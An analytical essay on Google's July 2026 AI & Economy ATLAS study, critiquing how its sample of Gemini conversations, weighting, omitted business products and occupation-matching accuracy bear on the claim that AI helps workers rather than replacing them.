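# Google's July 2026 study of whether AI helps workers or replaces them

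## What Google published and what it claimed

On 23 July 2026 Google published the first version of its AI & Economy ATLAS (Activity, Task, Landscape, and Adoption Study), which examines how people use the company's AI products at work and at home. The researchers infer what people do with AI from records of their conversations with it, not from surveys or payrolls. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) has eighteen authors, twelve from Google and six from its research laboratory Google DeepMind, including Google's chief economist, Fabien Curto Millet, and James Manyika, its president of research, labs, technology and society. Two outside economists also contributed. David Autor of MIT studies how technology changes jobs, and Diane Coyle of Cambridge wrote a signed comment on unpaid work in the home.

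The records cover 14,653,926 interactions from 6 to 19 April 2026, drawn from the Gemini app (Google's chatbot), AI Mode (the conversational form of its search engine) and the Gemini API, which lets other software send requests to Google's AI models. The authors found AI use in 68% of occupations, which together account for about 88% of US employment. In the median occupation with any AI use, people used it for 21% of the listed tasks. In work that calls for judgment or creativity, people tried to have AI do the whole task in under 10% of conversations. People in better-paid occupations used AI more, though car mechanics and machine repairers used it too. Over 86% of the conversations in the app and AI Mode had nothing to do with paid work. Much of the press summarized the findings as showing that AI is helping workers, not replacing them.

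### The basic terms, for an accountant

Economists who study automation usually treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks. An accountant prepares tax returns, checks ledgers against bank statements, explains new rules to clients and reviews a junior colleague's work. A machine may take over one of these tasks but not the others. Iscenko and colleagues took 18,797 task statements, covering about a thousand occupation titles, from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations.

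Automation means that AI does a task, or a major part of it, in place of a person. For example, an accountant gives AI a client's papers, asks for a finished tax return and files the result. Augmentation, which Iscenko and colleagues mostly call collaboration, means that AI helps a person who still does the task. The accountant might ask whether a certain deduction applies, then prepare the return herself. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), a usage study by Anthropic, had already used both terms. Its examples of augmentation were learning something and iterating on an output, and its example of automation was fulfilling a request with minimal human involvement.

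Where to draw the line between the two is partly a choice. If AI drafts a tax return and an accountant corrects it, Iscenko and colleagues count that as collaboration when the draft still needs substantial editing or is only one component of the task. So "help" includes both an answer that saves her ten minutes and a draft that saves her most of a day, and that difference may matter a good deal to her employer.

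A task is routine if somebody could write it out completely as rules. Posting standard invoices to the right account comes close. Non-routine tasks, such as deciding whether a client's odd payments point to fraud, need judgment, creativity or adaptation. Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued in 2003 that computers replaced people in routine tasks and made them more productive in non-routine ones. Language models can also do some non-routine work, so Iscenko and colleagues accept that the old pattern may not hold this time.

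Exposure is an estimate of how far AI could affect an occupation's tasks, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Iscenko and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Eloundou and colleagues that around 80% of the US workforce could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected. Accountants can be highly exposed even in a town where none of them has used AI. ATLAS measures use, which differs from both exposure and what later happens to jobs.

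### The authors' wording and the headlines

In their summary, Iscenko and colleagues write that they "do not find evidence in ATLAS" for the claim that AI is about to cause massive automation and displacement of white-collar work. They also describe ATLAS as "unable to shed much light" on several questions, including whether AI is holding down entry-level hiring. They later say that their sorting of conversations by what the user wanted "should not be considered definitive". In the closing discussion, they call the data "fundamentally observational" and leave the effect of AI on labour substitution to future research.

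The headlines were bolder than the report, to varying degrees. Hindustan Times' *Google Study Says AI Is Helping Workers, Not Replacing Them* (2026) had no qualification. Allwork.Space's *Google Study Says AI Has Reached 90% Of U.S. Jobs* (2026) continued with "Isn't Replacing Workers Yet", which leaves open whether it will later. The French technology site Developpez.com went furthest with *Une étude de Google conclut que l'IA ne menace pas les salariés* ("A Google study concludes that AI does not threaten employees"). Axios' *Google: AI adoption at work is broad, but automation remains limited* was closest to the report, and it describes tasks rather than people's jobs.

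The two weeks of conversations don't show whether anybody lost a job. The study compares Gemini use with official employment figures, which it uses to weight occupations by size. Those figures date from May 2024, almost two years before the conversations, so they can't show jobs that disappeared in 2025 or 2026.

The journalists' reassuring reading, however, was already present in Google's own summaries. The report's abstract calls AI use at work "overwhelmingly collaborative in nature", with much less caution than later sections. Google's public announcement, *Understanding the AI economy*, written by the two lead authors, was less cautious still. In the report, under 10% of conversations about non-routine thinking work are *attempts* to automate a task from end to end. In the announcement, Iscenko and Strand (2026) wrote that less than 10% of those interactions "fully automate tasks". Their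 wording describes results, but ATLAS has no record of what came of any conversation.

Descriptions of the 21% figure changed in a similar way. The report gives it for the median occupation among those with some AI use. The announcement applied it to "a typical job", and the Axios story said the average worker uses AI for 21% of tasks. The figure describes the task lists of whole occupations, not individual workers' use of AI. TechInformed, a trade publication, correctly referred to the median occupation with recorded use.

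LeadDev's *What 15 million Gemini conversations tell us about AI at work* (2026) erred in the other direction, telling software managers that Google's data showed adoption "stalling". The data came from a single two-week sample, which cannot show a trend.

### Finding no evidence of replacement, and showing that there is none

A hypothetical accounting firm has five accountants who occasionally ask Gemini about tax rules. In March it dismisses two of them because new bookkeeping software uses an AI model to process the invoices they used to enter. In April, Google's records would contain three people from the firm asking for help, rather than the five they would contain without the dismissals. The conversations would look collaborative either way. The two dismissed accountants would no longer produce conversations at work, and if the firm pays for its API access, the sample would also exclude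 the content of the software's requests.

Probability theory gives a way to say how much such a record is worth. Write *R* for "AI is replacing workers on a large scale" and *E* for what Google saw, conversations that mostly ask for help. Seeing *E* multiplies the odds of *R* by

P(*E* given *R*) / P(*E* given not-*R*).

How strongly a finding of mostly helpful conversations counts against *R* depends on how likely ATLAS was to pick up replacement if it was there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of *R* starts at 50% and that mostly helpful conversations had a 90% chance of turning up if no replacement was going on. If they had a 75% chance of turning up even with replacement under way, the ratio of the two chances is 0.83 and the probability of *R* falls only to about 45%. If large-scale replacement would nearly always have shown in the records, so that the chance was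 10% instead of 75%, the probability of *R* falls to 10%.

That likelihood is not zero, and it depends on the kind of replacement. If office workers had been handing whole tasks to the Gemini app on a large scale in April 2026, the authors should have seen far more requests to do the work from start to finish. Their result is evidence against that kind of replacement. It is much weaker evidence that employers have not installed automated systems or quietly stopped recruiting. The claim they address is also about the future (AI is "about to" displace people), and they write that reassurance in the present "should not preclude vigilance in the future".

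### The public debate and Google's interest

The study came out amid public concern about AI. On the day of publication, the Chinese financial news agency 财联社 (Cailian Press) reported in *谷歌研究：AI目前更多是在辅助员工 而非取代员工* (2026) that several large companies had explicitly linked layoffs to efficiency gains from AI over the past year. It added that US unemployment remained low overall and that economists disagreed about whether AI would eliminate jobs or only raise productivity. Unemployment among recent graduates, however, had risen 1.6 percentage points in three years to 5.6% in early 2026, according to SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy research, which noted that the rise had fed fears about AI. Iscenko and colleagues cite two surveys from 2026. In one, almost two thirds of Americans felt AI was advancing too rapidly. In the other, which Google ran with the polling firm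 Ipsos, concern in the United States was roughly double excitement.

Google has a financial interest in the answer. By its own count, the Gemini app had over 900 million monthly users in May 2026 and AI Mode had over a billion. The company also sells AI to employers, and the menu on the study's web page, Google's *ATLAS*, links to Gemini Enterprise, its product for businesses. Cailian Press said the question mattered greatly to Google's parent company, Alphabet, given mounting public opposition to AI over lost jobs and new data centres. It also said that some AI companies had recently shifted their emphasis from layoffs to productivity. In January, Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) had covered an Anthropic study with a similar message. Before ATLAS appeared, Platformer had also reported the views of one of its senior authors in *Google's James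 Manyika is betting that doomers are wrong about AI*.

None of this makes the findings wrong. Google's commercial incentives are mixed, since a company that sells AI to employers also gains when they believe it saves labour, and the word "shallow" is unlikely to help it sell AI. The authors also published some unwelcome results, including that AI use is concentrated in rich countries and well-paid occupations. They discussed the study's limitations at some length, including the lack of data from paid API traffic and business products such as Google Workspace. According to Axios, those products might show more automation, and Strand said that using their data "wasn't even an option", because Google keeps no logs for them.

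Google's interest in the results matters more because outsiders can check little of the work. Google restricts the dataset to a small team of researchers and does not keep the original conversations in it, so an outside economist could not sort the same conversations again. One of Google's own Gemini models labeled whether a user wanted a task done or wanted help. The authors tested how accurately their software assigns jobs and tasks, and they report the results in an appendix.

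The outside review was also not quite independent. Iscenko and colleagues thank Coyle and Autor for "contributions, guidance, and review" but list only their Cambridge and MIT affiliations. According to Google's *AI & Economy Research Program*, Autor holds a three-year visiting fellowship at Google, and Coyle belongs to a group of academic advisors whom the company describes as independent. The study also used a prompt published by Autor and Neil Thompson to sort tasks into routine and non-routine. Their review is a weaker check than one by people with no ties to the study or its sponsor, though Coyle and Autor are eminent in their fields and their comments may well have improved the report.

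### The questions behind the headline

For the accountant, whether "helping, not replacing" is right comes down to nine questions.

1. Did Google's sample include the kinds of AI use that would replace her, or mainly the kinds that would not?
2. When somebody asks about the tax implications of a contract, can software tell whether an accountant, a lawyer or a business manager is asking, and for which task?
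3. How many occupations does AI reach, and how much of the work in each?
4. Did the person want the tax return done, or help with doing it?
5. Do other AI companies find the same in their own records?
6. If a family prepares its own return with Gemini at home, has AI taken work from an accountant without appearing in any accountant's conversations?
7. Suppose AI only ever helps her. Will her firm then need more accountants or fewer, and what happens to her pay?
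8. Do total employment, layoffs and employers' own reports point to replacement?
9. Is anyone still hiring the young accountants who would have started in her firm this year?

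## Which conversations the study counted

Google's sample contains some of the AI use that could replace an accountant, but probably not most of it. Iscenko and colleagues sampled two products that people mostly use for private questions, and the free version of a third product that programmers build on. A company that automates its bookkeeping with AI is more likely to do so through products outside the sample.

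### Three products and their weights

The final sample contained about 14.65 million interactions, with about 5 million from each of the Gemini app, AI Mode and the Gemini API. These were grouped into 550,407 clusters of similar conversations. The researchers started with somewhat more interactions, then discarded every cluster with fewer than ten users.

In the app and AI Mode, an interaction is a whole conversation, however long. In the API, it is a single request and its response, because Google's logs don't link one request to the next. An accountant who spends an afternoon discussing a lease with the Gemini app may produce one interaction, while a program that submits 300 invoices one by one produces 300. The authors treat the two kinds of interaction as equivalent in their statistics on occupations and tasks, though they acknowledge there may be important differences.

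Equal samples provide plenty of data on each product, but they would distort any total, so Iscenko and colleagues weight each combination of country and product by how many conversations it actually had. Similarly, a pollster who interviews 1,000 people in Wyoming and 1,000 in California has to give each Californian more weight before describing the two states together.

The weights matter a great deal because work accounted for 13.5% of conversations in the app and AI Mode but 98.8% of API requests. The second figure seems to rest partly on an assumption. The authors cannot read paid requests, so when they calculate work shares they count all of them as work, and they leave Europe out. When they explain the weights, they do not say what share of all interactions came through the API. The table uses both percentages as reported and shows results for three possible API shares.

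| API's share of all interactions | Work's share of all interactions | API's share of work interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 33% (equal samples, no weights) | 42% | 79% |
| 10% | 22% | 45% |
| 1% | 14% | 7% |

As an invented example, suppose people wanted AI to do the whole task in 5% of work conversations in the app and AI Mode, but in 30% of API requests. The combined rate would be 25% in the first row of the table and 7% in the last, even though people behave the same way in both. Google's figure of under 10% for non-routine thinking work is also a combined rate, and readers can't tell how much of it comes from people typing questions and how much from software.

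Work makes up 13.5% of conversations but a larger share of the time people spend with Gemini, because work conversations tend to be notably longer than others. The authors also apply the 13.5% to Google's user numbers to estimate that between 135 million and 260 million people use Gemini for work each month. But the percentage is a share of conversations, and someone who asks about six recipes and one tax rule for work also uses Gemini for work, so the true number of people could well be higher.

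### Business use outside the sample

Paid API traffic is the study's most serious omission for judging whether AI replaces workers. Google does not log the content of paid requests, so the authors sampled only free API requests. For paid requests, they know only how many came from each country. A firm that runs all its invoices through Gemini every night would probably be paying, while free requests are more likely to come from students, hobbyists and developers trying out an idea. The omission therefore probably makes automation look rarer than it is.

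Nobody outside Google can say how large the gap is, but other companies' records suggest that it could be large. TechInformed reported that Anthropic classed 75% of its API customers' records as automation, compared with 45% of conversations in its chat product, though its definition of automation differs from Google's. If Google's unseen business traffic were as large as the work traffic in the sample, and 75% of it were automation, a 10% automation rate in the sample would become a combined rate of about 43%. Most use would still count as help, but it would no longer be accurate to call it "overwhelmingly collaborative".

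The authors' privacy rule, which discards any cluster with fewer than ten users, probably works in the same direction. It would tend to exclude unusual processes, whether or not they had taken over somebody's job. A process that one company has built for its own unusual paperwork may have only one user, even if it sends thousands of requests a day. A common process, such as reading receipts, would still be counted because many developers build something similar.

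Strand told Axios that Google keeps no logs for Google Workspace (its email and office software) or Gemini Enterprise. The effect of leaving these two products out is harder to guess. Gemini Enterprise is sold to employers, who have more reason than individual employees to automate a process from start to finish. Much of the AI use in Workspace is probably drafting emails or summarizing documents, which the authors would mostly count as help. Adding Workspace might therefore raise the number of tasks that AI is used for without raising the share of automation.

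Company subscriptions to the Gemini app are also missing. An accountant's question about a deduction can appear in the sample if she asks it from her own account, but not if she uses an account from her firm. Iscenko and colleagues suggest that this gap may explain the odd result that work makes up a smaller share of conversations in rich countries than in many poor ones. If companies in North America and Europe buy more subscriptions, more of their employees' work conversations go uncounted. The sample also probably underrepresents workers at the firms that have done the most to organize their use of AI.

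The study also leaves out Antigravity, Google's agentic coding tool. A programmer describes a feature, and the tool writes the code, runs it and fixes what fails, all by itself. Without this tool, the study almost certainly understates automation in programming. The omission matters less for accountants, though Antigravity does hint at how office work might look once similar tools handle ledgers.

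The authors had no API content, free or paid, from the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom or Switzerland. They note that this gap probably understates programming in rich countries as a group. If API users delegate more than people who type questions, it also understates automation in Europe. The effect on the American figures should be small, though locations are approximate. For example, a request sent by a server in the United States for a chatbot in Mexico counts as American.

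### Omissions that may favour automation

Some exclusions probably have the opposite effect. The authors dropped queries of fewer than ten tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model splits text into. Ten tokens are usually about seven or eight English words. Many queries that short are quick look-ups, such as "VAT rate on children's shoes", and would have counted as information retrieval, so dropping them makes help look slightly less common than it was.

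But short instructions can also hand over a lot of work. The authors left file attachments out of the data, so if an accountant uploads a client's papers and types "Prepare the return from these", the data can include the five-word request but not the papers. If the token limit ignores attachments, it could remove requests like this. If the request stays in the data for some other reason, Gemini's answer still shows what it produced, but much of the context is missing. The missing attachments probably make the classification noisier and somewhat more likely to miss delegation.

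Iscenko and colleagues left out two other Google consumer products, AI Overviews and Google Translate. AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results, have over 2.5 billion users and mostly provide information. Google Translate has over a billion users, and a person who translates a whole letter with it has automated a task that a translator might once have done. Since AI Overviews have more users, including both products might well have made AI use look even more like help, while raising the automation rate for translation.

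The study's records leave out people who don't use AI. Their absence doesn't change the share of conversations that seek automation, but it makes AI's place in the workforce look larger to anyone who reads the results as a description of all workers. If one accountant in ten used Gemini for a fifth of her tasks, the other nine would still work as before. The records also leave out users of ChatGPT, Claude and other rival products, which makes AI's reach look smaller. This omission could affect the automation rate too if people who delegate more prefer particular rivals, as some programmers may.

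These corrections are unlikely to cancel each other out. The omissions that favour automation mostly involve brief questions and consumer searches, where replacement was never likely. An employer who wanted a system to do an accountant's work would install it through the paid API or Gemini Enterprise, so even a much larger sample of the same three products would not include it.

### Two weeks in April

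The two weeks of data, from 6 to 19 April, are enough to compare occupations, countries and products during that period, and to show that some kinds of use exist. The study counted so many interactions that the broad percentages vary very little by chance.

The deadline for US tax returns, 15 April, fell in the middle of the fortnight the study sampled. Iscenko and colleagues caution that tax questions may have made some occupations more prominent. In the same passage, they list accountants and auditors among the occupations with relatively heavy use in rich countries. In a sample from August, accountants might have a smaller share and a different mix of requests. But it would be hard to tell whether a difference between April and August came from the season or from a change in how people use AI. To separate the two, Google would need samples from the same weeks in different years, sorted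 in the same way.

Even then, the records would not show how individual workers changed. For privacy, the authors replaced the identifiers in Google's logs with new ones that nobody can link back to the originals. If accountants as a group began to ask for more finished returns, the authors could detect that, but they could not tell whether the same accountants had changed their requests or those who only asked questions had left the profession.

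### From April to December 2026

AI models have become able to do much longer tasks since the sample was taken. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long a skilled person needs, so a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half the tasks that take such a person two hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

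In March 2026, a month before Google's sample, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, warned in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* against taking that number literally. Cotra gave a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the tests contained few very long tasks and the model was close to solving them all. By November METR had added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

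At that pace, the horizon would have roughly quadrupled between Google's sample and METR's November report. The figures only slightly more than doubled, from 12 hours to 27, but they come from different sets of tasks, and the March estimate is imprecise enough to fit either rate. Both rates imply that a user in December could hand over considerably more work than a user in April.

A horizon of 27 hours doesn't necessarily apply to accountants' work. METR's explanation of the method, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes the people who set the times as skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Models also remain weaker where success is a matter of judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026),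 which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, for instance, its staff considered none of the results useful. Delegation to AI may therefore spread sooner in matching a ledger to bank statements, which has a checkable answer, than in deciding whether a client's odd payments amount to fraud.

A model's capabilities do not show how people use it, but products that invite delegation have also reached the public since April. *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* (Fried, 2026) reported that OpenAI announced its personal agents, called Dots, on 29 September as a rival to Meta's agent, Muse. Each Dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). It keeps working after the user closes the chat, but it asks for approval before sensitive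 actions. Both companies' agents can reach a user's emails, logins and calendar, according to *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026).

OpenAI first offered Dots only to businesses and subscribers on its more expensive plans. On 2 December it opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Wider access does not show how much work people hand over to Dots, though, and many subscribers may want an agent mainly for shopping or family calendars.

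Google also introduced a product called Gemini agent to business customers on 8 October, in *Gemini at Work 2026* (Kurian, 2026). Kurian runs Google Cloud, and ATLAS does not include requests from Google Cloud's customers.

If Google repeated the study now, it would probably find more attempts at automation than in April, though no direct measurement confirms this. Agents would also make conversations a poorer unit of measurement. An accountant who asks ten separate questions in a week has ten conversations, but if she tells an agent once to reconcile the accounts every Friday, she has only one, even though the work continues for months. A count of conversations would show her using AI less when she had actually handed over more work.

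Google does not appear to have released a later version of ATLAS or added business data by early December 2026. On 1 October, its research page still listed only version 1.0. Iscenko and colleagues say they plan to widen the data considerably and that analysis of companies' own systems and of agents "will come in the future". Google expects ATLAS to be the first in a series, but in July it had not decided how often to publish updates.

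## How conversations were matched to jobs and tasks

Iscenko and colleagues inferred people's occupations from their requests, without knowing anyone's actual job. When they write that mechanics use AI, they mean that people made requests that look like work and resemble the tasks O*NET lists for mechanics. Google's software is fairly good at telling office work from car repair, but much worse at telling an accountant's work from a lawyer's or a business manager's, and it often gets the exact task wrong.

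### From a faulty tail light to an occupation

Suppose a mechanic opens the Gemini app and pastes in a job sheet that includes a customer's telephone number. The left tail light on the customer's car dims whenever the turn signal is on, and a new bulb hasn't helped. She asks how to test for a bad ground connection, and Gemini explains how to do it with a multimeter.

Automatic filters first delete the telephone number, along with any financial details, passwords, government identity numbers and health information. A Gemini model then reads what is left and classifies the conversation as work or non-work. Job hunting, interview practice and academic study count as non-work. This conversation is probably classified as work because it mentions a customer. Without that mention, the question could have come from a car owner at home, and it would then go into a separate set of categories for home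 life, taken from the American Time Use Survey.

Gemini next writes a summary of the conversation, with a sentence or two on the professional task and a list of the specialized knowledge and tools the task requires. The system then discards the full text. Every later decision about the mechanic's job uses only summaries, so any detail missing from the first one is lost.

Another model turns the summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Google DeepMind's tool OCTO (Observation Clustering and Taxonomy Organisation) uses the embeddings to sort conversations into clusters. Comparing every pair among 15 million summaries would take over 100 trillion comparisons, so OCTO uses hashing, a quick calculation that usually puts similar embeddings into the same bin. It compares only summaries that share a bin, and repeats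 the process with different bins to catch pairs it missed. Then it merges the closest neighbors, round by round, into clusters of roughly the size the researchers asked for.

The mechanic's conversation might join others about faulty car lights. The system then deletes clusters with fewer than 10 users, so an unusual fault stays in the data only if OCTO groups it with more common ones, which makes the cluster's description vaguer. The authors apply the same minimum to any later breakdown of the data, such as one occupation in one country. The remaining 550,407 clusters averaged about 27 interactions each.

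Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, one of Google's lighter models, writes a title and summary for each cluster and then assigns the work clusters to jobs in three steps. It chooses one of 34 groups of similar occupations, then an occupation title from that group, then a task from that occupation's list. The researchers made their own 34 groups because the official hierarchy has more levels, and each level adds a chance of error. The software forces Gemini to pick one of the listed options and shuffles their order, since language models tend to pick options in certain positions more often. Larger Gemini models gave similar results.

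The mechanic's cluster might be matched to automotive service technicians and mechanics, with the task of testing vehicle components and systems. But everyone in the cluster gets the same label, and rewiring is a separate task on the list. If Gemini had chosen a group of electrical trades at the first step, it could not have chosen a mechanic's task later. The list of jobs is also American, while the conversations come from all over the world, so occupations with no US equivalent are more likely to be mislabeled.

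### Tests on conversations that Gemini wrote

Checking the labels is hard because users rarely state their occupation, let alone the O*NET task they are working on. Iscenko and colleagues therefore had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite write 16,050 work conversations and 2,751 private ones, each based on a detailed category they had picked at random. They asked for prompts that a real person might submit, with typos and abbreviations. Some prompts were short and vague, and others came with messy spreadsheets or meeting notes. The researchers then ran these synthetic conversations through the procedure and counted how often it recovered the intended category.

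Separately, three in-house annotators judged whether the labels for 120 clusters of real work conversations were reasonable. The two sets of results differ widely.

| Decision | Number of options | Correct on synthetic conversations | Judged reasonable by annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work or non-work | 2 | 93.7% | |
| Major occupation group | 23 | 71.6% | 96.1% |
| Occupation title | 1,016 | 42.5% | 92.8% |
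| Exact task | 18,797 | 22.6% | 85.8% |
| Broad type of task | 5 | 70.4% | |

The five broad types are routine thinking work, non-routine thinking work, routine manual work, non-routine manual work and dealing with people. For this check, the authors compared the type of the task Gemini had chosen with the type of the intended task. They did not ask Gemini to choose a type directly.

The software found the exact task 22.6% of the time, far more often than random guessing, which would find it about once in 19,000 tries. But it was still wrong more than three times out of four. Even when it had the right occupation, it found the right task only about half the time (22.6 divided by 42.5).

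These percentages don't directly measure accuracy on real conversations. Except for the work/non-work decision, the authors scored whole clusters, counting a label as correct if it matched the most common intended category in the cluster. Conversations in the cluster that belonged to other categories did not count as errors, which overstates the software's accuracy. But the test had only 16,050 conversations for 18,797 tasks, so a test cluster must often have mixed several tasks, whereas a real one can contain dozens of people asking nearly the same thing. Identifying exact tasks was therefore probably harder in the test than it is with real conversations.

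Another problem is that the same Gemini model wrote the conversations and labeled the clusters. The authors acknowledge that Gemini may supply more context than real people do, or leave verbal cues that a Gemini classifier can easily pick up. Research on simulated users suggests the first worry is justified. In *AutoSim* (2026), a study of conversational search, messages from a model playing a user averaged 37.5 words, against 12.8 for real people. Telling the model to be terse, or showing it short messages from real users, didn't solve the problem, and a classifier could still tell simulated messages from real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people and found the simulated users too cooperative and too alike. AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The typos and sentence fragments in Google's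 simulated conversations may therefore have helped less than the authors hoped.

Evidence for the second worry is weaker. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), Xu, Agrawal and colleagues had Gemini, GPT and Claude models write translation tests and mark the answers. On average, each model ranked its own translations first, but the tests used languages with little text to learn from, such as Bemba and Aymara. The models' styles were much less distinctive in widely used languages, so the effect may be small for English conversations.

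### Why the annotators approved so many labels

The annotators approved 85.8% of the exact tasks, nearly four times the share that the software got right on synthetic conversations. Much of the gap probably comes from the question the annotators answered, which was whether most of the activities in a cluster could fit the label, or were "close enough" that the mismatch would not significantly distort the economic interpretation.

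Many labels can pass that test. For example, a question about the tax implications of a contract might come from a lawyer, an accountant or a business operations specialist. The synthetic test records an error if the intended answer was the lawyer and Gemini chose the accountant, but an annotator could sensibly approve any of the three.

Google's procedure has to assign each conversation to one task, but several often fit. In an independent project, *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) matched chats from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, to O*NET tasks. For each work-related chat, they took the three nearest tasks and used a model to identify which ones shared the chat's core skill or activity. In 62% of the chats with at least one match, all three tasks matched.

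The annotators also saw Gemini's label before they judged it, which makes agreement easier. In another exercise, they chose the major occupation group for 120 clusters themselves. Gemini's choice matched the answer of at least two annotators 85% of the time, about 11 percentage points below the approval rate for labels Gemini had already assigned. The annotators had at most four minutes for each cluster and saw only its summary, so they could not have noticed if the summary described mechanics but half the people in the cluster were car owners.

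Handa and colleagues had obtained almost the same approval rate at Anthropic, where reviewers found the exact task acceptable in 86% of 150 examples. Those reviewers could read the original conversations, because the researchers used ones on which users had sent feedback. That is a better check than reading summaries, although people who send feedback may not be typical users. The reviewers still judged only whether a label was acceptable, so the result doesn't show how often another label would have been better.

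Iscenko and colleagues treat the accuracy and approval rates as useful bounds on how far to trust the detailed labels. The annotators' figures are the better guide to whether a label is defensible. But comparing how much accountants and lawyers use AI requires the correct label, and the synthetic figures, despite their faults, are a better guide to how often the labels are correct.

### How well people and models do elsewhere

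Perfect accuracy is the wrong standard for Google's software because some of the error comes from the categories themselves. Iscenko and colleagues cite a 1983 study by Wesley Mellow and Hal Sider, who compared US workers' answers in a government survey with their employers' records. The answers and records differed on the worker's broad occupation in 17% of cases, even with only 11 categories, and on the detailed occupation in 42%.

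In *Working with AI*, a Microsoft study, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) compared human and model labels for 195 conversations. They measured agreement with kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was about 0.51 between pairs of people and about 0.40 between people and the model. They blamed unclear boundaries between categories and wrote that there was often no clear right answer. Their categories were also broader than Google's exact tasks. According to *Where can AI be used?* (2026), Microsoft and OpenAI match conversations only to general work activities, while Anthropic tries to identify single tasks.

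In the best recent test of a language model on occupations, Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues (2026) gave a model 36,062 people's descriptions of their own jobs from a health study, along with the official guide to an international list of occupations (*Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation*). The model chose the same code as the experts 70.7% of the time at the broadest level and 42.6% at the most detailed, which had 390 codes. Experts at different centers agreed with each other in only 51% to 56% of cases.

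Those results are almost identical to Google's 71.6% and 42.5%, partly by coincidence, since the lists of jobs differ. But Google's software had a harder problem, because it had to choose among more than twice as many occupations and infer the job from a request, while people in the health study had described their jobs. It did equally well, which may be another sign that Gemini's conversations were too easy, though a stronger model could also explain it.

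The model in the health study did especially badly on bookkeepers, giving them the correct code only 2.3% of the time. It coded more than half of them as accounting clerks and a fifth as accountants. Both jobs also involve keeping accounts, but neither is in the same broad group as bookkeepers, so the model usually got even the broad group wrong.

Mistakes like these matter less for some purposes, such as estimating whether workers were exposed to dust, fumes or pesticides, because jobs that are easy to confuse often carry similar hazards. When Langezaal and colleagues used the codes to estimate exposure to such hazards, the results agreed with estimates from the experts' codes in 89.9% to 98.6% of cases. Agreement was this high partly because most workers were not exposed to most of the hazards. Among workers who were exposed, agreement on solvents was only about 75%.

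### When private conversations count as work

The step that separates work from non-work conversations scored highest in Google's tests, at 93.7%, but its errors could distort the results most. The test samples contained equal numbers of work and private conversations. In the Gemini app and AI Mode, private conversations are far more common, so even a small error rate can mean that many of them are counted as work.

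As an illustration, suppose that the software errs equally often in both directions, labeling 6.3% of private conversations as work and 6.3% of work conversations as private. Let *t* be the true share of work. The software labeled 13.5% of conversations as work, so

0.135 = 0.937*t* + 0.063(1 − *t*),

which gives *t* = 0.082, or 8.2%. Out of 1,000 conversations, about 82 would really be work, and the software would find 77 of them. It would also label 58 of the 918 private conversations as work. Of the 135 conversations in the work pile, 43% would not belong there. Google's estimate of 135 to 260 million people using Gemini for work each month would fall to about 80 to 160 million if it shrank in proportion.

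The software may make one kind of error more often than the other, but Iscenko and colleagues report only its overall accuracy. If it only missed work conversations, the true share of work would be 15.4%. If it only mislabeled private conversations as work, the true share would be about 1%. Both extremes are unlikely, but the published accuracy doesn't rule out either.

A check on real conversations was less encouraging than the synthetic test. On 110 chats from WildChat, the software matched the majority of annotators on work or non-work 85% of the time. The annotators often disagreed among themselves (kappa 0.48). The software and the annotators differed partly because only the software had detailed instructions on excluding job hunting and education. The error rate in Google's own data can't be 15% in both directions, because the software would then have labeled at least 15% of conversations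 as work even if none were, and it labeled fewer than that. The true error rate in the app and AI Mode remains unknown.

Other researchers have defined work differently. Somerstep and colleagues classed 47% of their WildChat chats as relevant to work, more than three times Google's share. Their users were different, but they also counted anything related to "career activities". Handa and colleagues asked only whether a conversation possibly involved an occupational task. When they checked the conversations that met this test, 23% were not work. Most of those still matched some job's tasks, so a conversation with someone planning her own diet could be matched to a dietitian's tasks.

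This problem probably affects API requests less, since Iscenko and colleagues describe them as much more likely to contain work tasks. How much it distorts Google's overall results for occupations therefore depends on what share of the work data came from the API, which is unreported.

### Which findings the errors leave standing

Iscenko and colleagues respond to the low scores on exact tasks by mostly avoiding exact task matches. They combine tasks into broad groups, and where they do use single tasks, they check only whether a task appears, not how often.

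Classification errors are less likely to distort the study's general picture of AI use at work, because that picture relies on broad groups. Thinking tasks make up about half of O*NET's list but 86% of the work interactions, while manual tasks make up 28% of the list and about 5% of the interactions. The software gets the type of task right 70% of the time, so its errors could hardly explain so large a difference. Its mistakes also tend to fall between similar fields, such as two kinds of office work, rather than between fields as different as cooking and programming. In the synthetic test, it confused management with business and finance, and sales with office support, two to three times as often as the size of those groups would predict.

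Rankings of single occupations are much less protected from matching errors. Google's list of the most over-represented jobs includes financial analysts and market research analysts, but some of the conversations assigned to them may belong to accountants or managers. The distinction between routine and non-routine thinking work also calls for caution, because the study's figure for attempted automation depends on it. The software that classifies what users wanted also receives the assigned occupation and task, so a wrong task can cause it to misclassify what the user wanted.

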